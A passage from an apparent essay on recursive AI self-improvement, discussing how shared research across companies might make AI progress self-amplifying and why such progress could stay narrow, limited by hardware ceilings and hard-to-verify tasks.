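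The feedback may also be stronger across the industry than inside any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation's research is. Such a distributed system would include people and machines at many competing companies, and could arise without anyone planning it.

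Even self-sustaining progress might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broader ones that the rest of the economy needs. Agents can test an algorithm's speed within hours, so they may become superhuman at finding faster algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Some of the gains are also tightly limited. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could then come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can't improve begin to hold back the rest. A collective that accelerated in this way might outdo every human organisation at designing algorithms long before it could run a hospital.
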